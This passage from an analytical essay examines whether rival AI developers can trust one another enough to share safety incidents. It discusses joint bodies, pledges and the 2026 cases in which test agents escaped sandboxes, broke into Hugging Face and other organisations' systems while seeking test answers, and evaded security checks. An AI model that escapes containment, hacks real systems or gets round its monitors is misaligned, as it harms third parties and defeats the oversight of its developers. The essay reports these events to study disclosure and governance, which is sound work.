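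The feud is poor evidence that the two companies could not share incidents. As in Putnam's Italian regions, open conflict need not rule out compromise. According to Infocom, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, was telling reporters by September that the company had been working with Anthropic and DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks. He gave no details, but weeks of staff time are better evidence of willingness to cooperate than a friendly remark.

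### The employees' letter

Employees of competing AI developers published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The signatories, who number 1,171 in one copy, ask the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let developers "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.

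Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter along with several of his co-founders. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. People from Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines also signed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*. The signatures are strong evidence that people at different companies share a concern about the pace of development, but much weaker evidence of trust, because signing didn't require anyone to rely on a competitor.

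The letter's wording suggests that the signatories saw the same difficulty as Hume did with his farmers. They say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories are asking for something closer to assurance than trust, since people who trusted their rivals to follow them would have less need to bring in a government.

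John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He thought the letter would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer at one company may privately want to share warnings but assume that her counterpart elsewhere would find the idea naive. Once both have signed the letter, she has less reason to assume this, even if neither has learned whether the other can keep a secret.

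The signatories also disagree about what should follow. The Decoder quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who hoped the new governance tools would not become excessive, and Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. Among their employers, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

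### Nine hours in September

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that developers should slow down. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but its details needed work.

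These posts show what the executives were prepared to say in public. An executive who privately expected his rivals to cheat could have written every one of them, since agreeing that everybody should slow down requires no sacrifice until somebody does. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may also have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on worse terms. Musk had a commercial reason to agree as well, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, as IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out. On Hardin's account, Musk has reason to treat a customer well if he wants to keep it, so the business tie might itself support a limited kind of trust.

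Amodei and Altman both promised to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's, which would place a burden on their companies. Amodei's plan for Anthropic included desks, badges and company laptops. If they kept that promise, rivals could rely on the evaluators' findings instead of taking either man's word. Musk had suggested in July that developers give competitors early access to new models to check for security risks, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. His proposal is also a form of monitoring, quite similar to the way Ostrom's irrigators watched one another.

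The executives agreed less on the details. Amodei wanted the government to consider an antitrust exemption for safety work, while Altman wrote the next day that companies need not wait for one. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but insisted that AI must not be controlled by "a handful of entities", as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports.

### Those outside the agreement

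Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Yet Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and the chief scientist of its AI division had signed the July letter. A company can evidently object to common standards and still share some information, and its researchers can want more coordination than its chief executive does.

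Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller developer, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading companies keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar charge and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture". These suspicions need not stop three large companies from telling each other about accidents, but they make it harder to extend the arrangement to more companies. The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would have this problem from the start.

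Trust between American and Chinese developers seems to be weaker still. Amodei argues in his essay that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects would overtake them and endanger national security. An American executive who accepts this will think that the harm from giving a Chinese developer any technical help far outweighs the developer's gain. In the disclosure game, if sending a report harms a developer more than receiving one helps it, sharing isn't worthwhile even with complete trust. Some warnings might still be worth sharing, such as how to stop an escaped agent from spreading, because they would help prevent an accident without making anyone's models more capable.

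### Whose trust an institution needs

Saying that two companies trust each other hides the fact that different people in them decide different things. An engineer has to notice a failure and want to explain it. An executive has to allow the company to take part, and a lawyer usually has to approve what it sends. Suppose that the chances of getting past the three are 90, 80 and 20 per cent, and that their decisions are independent. About 14 per cent of reports then get out. Making the engineer certain to cooperate raises this to only 16 per cent, but doubling the lawyer's figure doubles the total to 29. (These numbers are invented too.)

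Among American developers, premise 5 seems least convincing for researchers, many of whom know one another and say publicly that they want coordination. It is more plausible for executives, although they agreed in September despite their hostility. Trust may be the wrong thing to look for in lawyers, because their job is to protect the company if the other side behaves badly.

An institution can be built to depend mainly on one of these groups. If the lawyers agreed once on a category of findings that engineers could always send, later sharing could rely largely on friendships between researchers. A testing scheme under a detailed contract depends less on the researchers and more on the lawyers. According to Mint, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating such a scheme in 2026, under a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data. These two companies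 share more history than almost any other pair of rivals, and they still wanted the terms in writing. That could be a sign of distrust, but companies on good terms also sign contracts.

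## How joint AI safety bodies formed and what they do

The testing contract between OpenAI and Anthropic is one of several joint arrangements that AI companies have tried or planned since 2016. Founding a joint body is fairly easy, because a company can sign a statement and send someone to meetings without revealing much. Persuading members to share information that could embarrass them is much harder. That rivals have formed a body is therefore weak evidence about premise 4, which concerns whether they share incidents once it exists.

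### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to study AI's effects and agree on good practice. Apple joined a few months later, as did many charities and universities. No accident prompted its founding, and several of the senior researchers who set it up already knew one another.

Goodwill may have been enough to found the Partnership on AI, a promising start on the trust-first view, but it did not lead members to report their own accidents. Members mainly had to pay dues and take part in discussions, and none had to disclose a failure. In 2020 the Partnership launched a database of AI incidents drawn from news reports and other public sources. Anyone could check the entries, but they contained little that members had kept to themselves. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, left that year. So did Access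 Now, a digital rights group, which wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

### How the Frontier Model Forum began

In July 2023, under government pressure, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would share information about the risks of their models and set up or join a forum for common safety standards. Five days later, four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta, which had made the same promises, joined in 2024.

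The Forum's founding companies also had earlier ties to one another. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, Google had invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Investors want the companies they fund to avoid accidents, so these ties gave the companies some assurance about one another as well as familiarity. They also make the Forum a poor test of whether companies without such ties could found a similar body.

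The Frontier Model Forum's mandate included building secure ways to share safety information, but its members took twenty months to agree on how. They announced their agreement on 28 March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum says it had spent the past year working with members' experts and lawyers to settle what the companies could share and to put legal protections in place.

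If distrust had been the main obstacle, we might expect the members to have spent that year on small exchanges to see who kept confidences, and they did make some. The Forum notified researchers at the other firms about several jailbreaks (ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards) that Anthropic had published. It also notified them about OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. The two companies were publishing this material anyway, so they gave up little by having it passed on.

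Most of what the Forum describes, however, was legal work. That fits the view that developers need assurance more than trust, although lawyers' caution may itself reflect doubts about what the other companies will do. Some of the caution may also have been unnecessary, because current and former American antitrust officials have said they doubt that safety work needs a special exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

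### What the Forum's members may share

The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt its training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and a member can report who is attacking and how. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or carrying out a cyberattack.

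The agreement also limits what members may do with the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and fixing flaws in a member's own systems. A company that used a rival's report to make its products more capable would break the agreement. If members keep to this rule, sending a report puts a company at less of a competitive disadvantage.

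But the rule would be hard to enforce. If a report explains how a model became unexpectedly good at chemistry, the engineers who read it can't forget it when they design their next model, and the sender would struggle to prove that they had used it. Members still have to trust one another on this part of the agreement.

The agreement is less clear about incidents. In the earlier example, Alder's agent escaped through a badly configured server. The server would probably count as a vulnerability, and the agent's ability to exploit it as a capability of concern. But the categories describe weaknesses, attackers and abilities, so Alder could warn the others about the server without mentioning that its own agent had already used it.

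Sharing within the Forum is also voluntary. In the disclosure game, cooperation lasted because each firm treated its rival's silence as a breach and stopped sharing in return. A Forum member that doesn't report a near miss breaks no rule the Forum has described, so the other members have no agreed reason to respond.

### The Forum's record

The Frontier Model Forum's main account of results, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published on 16 February 2026, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack.

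Outsiders can't easily check these claims. The Forum has not published the agreement's text or the number of reports members have sent, and it has not said whether a company that misuses a report faces any penalty. After the first quarter of its aviation programme, NASA could say how many reports it had received and how many of its alerts had led to action. The Forum could publish similar totals without revealing whose failures were reported.

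An independent researcher could also look for evidence of sharing by testing the models. If a jailbreak that works on many companies' models soon stops working on Forum members' models but keeps working on others, members are probably passing on warnings and acting on them, though they might just have better security teams. A fair comparison would separate jailbreaks reported to the Forum from unreported ones, and the researcher would need the Forum's help to know which were which.

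According to press reports in April 2026, members were also using the Forum to share signs that other developers were copying their models by training new ones on the models' answers. Rivals have good reason to share this information, because they all lose if a cheap copy appears, the culprit is an outsider, and a company that reports an attempt has little to be embarrassed about. The reports suggest that competitors will use the channel when they have a common opponent. It is much less clear whether they would use it to admit that one of their own agents had attacked somebody, and the Forum's published results don't answer that question.

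Extending the agreement beyond the Forum's members has been slow. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other companies, starting with frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Members may be reluctant to rely on companies they know less well, but newcomers' lawyers may be just as likely a cause of delay, since the Forum took a year to arrange legal protections for its own members.

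### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results on 27 August. They gave each other access through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests to a model, and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulated situations, looking for behaviour such as flattering users, resisting oversight or helping with crimes. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with things like making drugs or planning attacks. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

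OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions chosen to elicit made-up answers, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often and made more mistakes.

The safety tests involving Anthropic and OpenAI are probably the best public evidence of cooperation between rival developers, because anyone can read the results and each company published some that favoured its competitor. Between the tests and their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, so the two companies could evidently keep a commercial dispute separate from safety work.

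But the exercise didn't require much trust. Both companies already sold access to these models, and either could withdraw the other's access at any time. Each also wrote its own tests and decided what to publish. Such testing can find flaws a company doesn't know about, but it doesn't replace incident sharing because it can't reveal what has already gone wrong inside that company.

*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the legally binding agreement the two companies were negotiating in September 2026 would also work through API access. The agreement was not final, and its details could still change. Because it would cover models already on sale, a tester might find a fault only after customers had begun to rely on the model. Testing before release would find faults sooner, but it would also show each company what its rival was about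 to launch.

Agreements between pairs of companies also multiply quickly. Six developers would need 15 agreements to all test one another, and a seventh developer would add six more. With a central body, each developer needs only one agreement.

### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test leading models before companies released them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of his proposal. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported about nine days later that the companies hoped to open the body, tentatively named SAFA, by the end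 of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

The companies had wanted the government to be involved. The White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. If the three had thought mutual trust was enough to build such a body on, they would have had less reason to ask for a regulator first.

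SAFA's planned work goes well beyond the Forum's. It would support third-party tests of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to do enough.

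The founders modeled their organization on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. This is an odd choice for an organization without government oversight, because American law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and a firm that leaves generally has to stop dealing with the public.

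SAFA would have no comparable power over a developer. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers have not been set out. If no law backed SAFA, a company that left might suffer little more than bad publicity. SAFA would then resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care in its early years, even if its standards were much better. It could become more like INPO, the nuclear utilities' body, if insurers or large customers began to require developers to have SAFA's approval, because leaving would then cost a developer money.

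Membership is just as unsettled. According to 李, the planners did not expect Meta and many developers of open models to be among the first companies assessed, but SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would set that threshold. This gives some weight to the complaint by Cohere's Aidan Gomez that the leading American companies were forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A company can be willing to report its accidents but still object to rivals deciding which of its products need testing.

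The planners seem to have wanted leaders who would be respected outside the three companies. They discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed White House science policy under President Biden. They also considered Beth Barnes, founder of the AI-testing non-profit METR, as a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. INPO's founders made a similar choice when they hired an admiral.

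By early December 2026 there was no confirmed report that SAFA had opened. A person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that founding such organisations may not solve much, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry. SAFA could address that doubt by publishing its incident rules and the consequences for members that break them.

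### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The alliance is a group of companies that develop and share security tools. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it. On 4 August the group proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports.

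Of all the AI bodies, SAFE comes closest on paper to NASA's aviation reporting system. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would promptly notify any affected organisation. Reviewers would then examine everything that contributed to the failure, from the model and its safeguards to the people supervising it. No single company would control the findings. SAFE could also publish tests and detection rules for others to use directly, which would make it harder to guess whose accident had prompted them.

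Confidentiality is especially important in a body with many members. The alliance had more than 120 members in August. If each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of keeping a report secret, a report sent by one member to 119 others would stay secret only about 30 per cent of the time. With five recipients, it would stay secret 95 per cent of the time. The Forum's members can reasonably send each other full details, but SAFE would have to remove most details from a report before passing it on.

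NASA's system attracted pilots mainly by protecting them from punishment in return for reporting. The draft offers only confidentiality and leaves existing legal duties as they are. A company would still be better off reporting nothing unless it expected useful reports in return, and in an exchange open to this many members, it would be hard to tell who was holding back. The government's cybersecurity exchange had similar weaknesses and attracted very few contributors.

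SAFE would also miss some of the most useful reports. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that as of October 2026 Microsoft belonged to the alliance, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did not. Asked whether members would share with rivals, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, admitted that companies would always wonder whether doing so was best for them. He also described the alliance as a way for Nvidia to "get ahead of the conversation" about new laws. The breach prompted the group's formation, but the prospect of regulation was also a motive, as it was for the nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island.

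### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much less of a joint institution. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls. The accord named no auditors and is not legally binding, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) reports.

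The government did follow it up. Its AI task force formally adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December members of the task force met the signatories, with xAI's parent company SpaceX taking its place, and they settled on dates that CNA reports:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
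- By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by the same date to review its compliance.

The accord is easier to check than most voluntary promises because it sets dates, such as 1 January for having an auditor in place. But none of these steps requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or share them with the other signatories. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to keep the company happy. Unlike INPO's visiting engineers, the auditor would probably not share the consequences of an accident.

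The six companies could therefore sign the accord without trusting one another at all. It might still help them share incidents later. If every developer had a reliable internal record of its incidents and an auditor who had seen it, a joint body could ask the auditor whether a member had left anything out. That would raise the chance of detecting a hidden near miss, the task at which substitutes for trust have looked weakest. No one has announced such a plan, and the companies would have to let their auditors answer.

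### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France held a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 participants joined by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list that Government.nl published the next day in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI. The American treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

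The declaration covers the sharing of incidents between companies more directly than the accord does. Its signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of exchanging timely information about serious ones and about "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would include many near misses. They also see value in exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They make firmer commitments elsewhere, such as disclosing known risks and having ways to shut down a model, even during training.

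The signatories thus made firmer promises about what they do with their own models than about what they tell others. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce it. As with the accord, a company could sign while expecting very little from its competitors.

Governments are also discussing how to share incidents among themselves. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot programme for sharing reports of serious failures and near misses. He said this would "build confidence before moving towards a wider framework," according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. His plan follows the same order that Locke saw among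 the mozzarella makers, with limited cooperation first and more trust later. But the pilot was only a suggestion, and governments don't compete for customers as developers do.

### What came first

If trust largely decided which companies cooperate, we would expect the companies with the best relations to have joined the same bodies. The table shows where six companies stood between October and early December 2026.

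| Company | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA (planning) | Open Secure AI Alliance | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the same choice in all five cases, although they had the best-known feud of any pair. They also have a lot in common, since both sell access to leading models and both have had models attack real targets during tests. Microsoft, a longstanding investor in OpenAI, chose differently from it in three of the five cases. Shared exposure to the same risks and critics seems to explain these choices better than good relations do. This is only a rough check, because it covers only six companies and their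 positions could change quickly.

The timing also suggests that outside events did more than trust to start these bodies. The Forum followed a promise to the White House, and the Nvidia alliance followed a breach. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed ahead with SAFA after a federal plan had stalled, and governments convened the meetings that produced the accord and the Paris call. Only the Partnership on AI began without a shock or an official demand, and it asked less of its members than the Forum or SAFA later would.

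A defender of the trust-first view can fairly reply that the outside events explain only when these bodies formed. The leading American developers were already connected by former colleagues and investments, and those ties may have been necessary even if they weren't sufficient. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum or signed the accord or the Paris call, as one would expect if trust had to come first. But this doesn't show that a lack of trust kept them out, because American and Chinese companies also have different governments, and some American executives believe that helping a Chinese rival would endanger national security.

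Only the Forum and the tests between OpenAI and Anthropic have produced results so far. The Forum's members spent a year on legal protections before they signed, which supports the argument that developers need assurance first. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models first and negotiated a binding agreement a year later. They could do this because neither had much to lose from a test of products already on the market. Neither arrangement has yet shown that a developer will tell its rivals about a serious failure that the rivals could not have discovered on their own.

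## What the incidents of 2026 and the law show about disclosure

In 2026, AI models from four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members broke into other organisations' computer systems. Each developer had reasons to keep its failure quiet, and the others could have learned from it, so these cases are the best evidence so far about what hinders disclosure. The sample is biased, however, because it leaves out incidents that stayed secret, which nobody outside the companies can count.

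### Five cases

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security problems got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) says they were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't know either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew up a chronology from OpenAI's August presentation. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found, learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them, and realised that the attackers were its own agents. It told the public the next day.

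That announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 test runs a Claude model had reached the internet and entered real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had supplied the test environments, and neither company had realised that these environments were connected to the internet.

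Irregular also worked on the tests in which models from Meta and Google escaped. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's model entered a company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed the break-in on 5 August. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google confirmed this only after questions from The Wall Street Journal.

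In the remaining case, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending, not taking part in a security test. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

| Case | Event (2026) | Developer knew | Who told whom first | Delay after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
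| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | 5 days, then 10 |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic told Irregular and the victims on 27 July, and the public on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Meta: one company | Not public | Not public | The press told the public in early August | Unknown |
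| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Irregular told Google in late July; the press told the public on 18 September | Two to three months, then about four |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI told the agency on 10 September; the prime minister told the public later that month | 84 days |

Only Anthropic told the public about its own case before somebody else did, though OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it. The details missing from Meta's row were still missing when Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to the company's chief executive on 7 August. Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for a time-stamped account of when Meta had detected the break-in and whom it had told.

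### Where the time went

Much of the delay came before the developers knew that anything had happened, so more trust between rivals could not have shortened that part of it. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case and three days to notify the organisations it could reach. In the Medicare case, up to 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed.

OpenAI had earlier signs of the trouble that led to the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. At the time these probably looked like near misses, and a warning then would have been more useful to other developers than anything OpenAI said in July. But OpenAI could hardly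 have warned its rivals about a danger that its own staff did not think serious enough to justify stopping a test.

In early July OpenAI found that its agents had exploited a flaw in another company's software, and it reported the flaw to that company. Security teams have reported flaws this way for decades, and they have familiar customs about whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling other developers how its agents had behaved. It did not need to trust the software maker to report the flaw, which suggests that a settled procedure can partly substitute for trust.

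Developers gave various reasons for waiting to disclose incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information," according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Google thought its case did not need publicity because nobody was harmed. Both explanations would make sense even if the companies trusted one another completely, but a company that really feared losing customers would probably give them too.

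OpenAI's own rules add to the delay. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, together with six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the Medicare case was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for a month. Cases that affect an outside organisation go on OpenAI's "Slow Track". Victims need time to repair their systems before attackers read about the incident, but these are also the cases other developers most need to hear about, so a confidential channel would be most useful here.

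Telling the authorities did not spread the warning quickly either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces OpenAI's email through documents the Australian government released in November. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they first looked at the message nearly 36 hours after it arrived. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived, on the day a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told it. The agency's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The agency treated the incident as a website weakness it had to repair, and spreading the lesson about AI agents was not its job.

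### Whether developers warned one another

There is no public record of one of these developers privately telling another about an incident before the news came out. Some may have done so, because the Frontier Model Forum's channel is confidential. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had found the details of the channel's use unclear the previous November.

The dates suggest that any private warning about Hugging Face achieved little. OpenAI learned that it was responsible only a day before it told everyone, and Anthropic says the public announcement prompted its search. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI. They would have had less reason to do so after a full private account, although some may have worked for companies outside the Forum or wanted the public to have the details too.

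The closest thing to a private warning went through Irregular. Anthropic told the firm on 27 July what it had found. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* quotes an Irregular representative as saying the firm notified "all relevant labs" in late July, and Google says it learned about Gemini from that notice. Anthropic's discovery may therefore have reached a competitor within days, without either company having to trust the other. But nobody has publicly shown that Anthropic's report led to Google's notice, and Irregular was running its own investigation and may have found Google's case independently.

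Irregular happened to serve as a neutral intermediary. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that it worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so it could see a problem that each of them saw only in part. But a developer that used a different testing firm might not have heard about the problem. Irregular had also helped cause it, and its income depends on the companies it would have to expose. A joint institution could do the same job for every developer and publish the lesson afterwards.

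Public disclosure prompted other searches. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and encouraged other developers to do the same. OpenAI widened its own search and found the Medicare case. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. A public statement has an advantage over a private channel because it reaches developers that the sender does not know or would not choose to help.

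Disclosing may also be easier after a rival has done so, because a company can then compare its own failures with the rival's. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed several ways in which its own incidents were less alarming, including that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. Yet Google could have followed three rivals and still said nothing in public for about seven weeks, so rivals' disclosures did not always make disclosure attractive.

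The cases also show that victims can rarely expose a developer that stays silent. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The evidence is mostly in the developers' own records. An auditor who read a random 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs would have had only a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six that went wrong. Monitoring would have to cover all the records, which is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its own search.

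### What the reporting laws covered

If developers won't report their failures voluntarily, the law could require them to. California and the European Union both had reporting requirements in force by July 2026, but neither set of requirements clearly applied to the year's best-known incident.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. As passed in 2025, it covers deaths and injuries that result when a developer loses control of a model or somebody steals or tampers with one. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. This is understandable,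 since nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

SB 53's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This part is harder to dismiss, because METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that examined the breach, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at OpenAI as well as at Hugging Face. Lawyers could disagree about whether that amounts to deceiving the developer and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely, so a developer that wanted to stay silent could find an argument for doing so.

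The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web explains that this duty begins once a company puts a model on the market, whereas OpenAI says the incident was mainly caused by an internal research model it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal prototype, was also involved, so the duty may cover part of the incident. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. It may have thought the law required this, or preferred not to argue about it, and in either case the duty probably helped.

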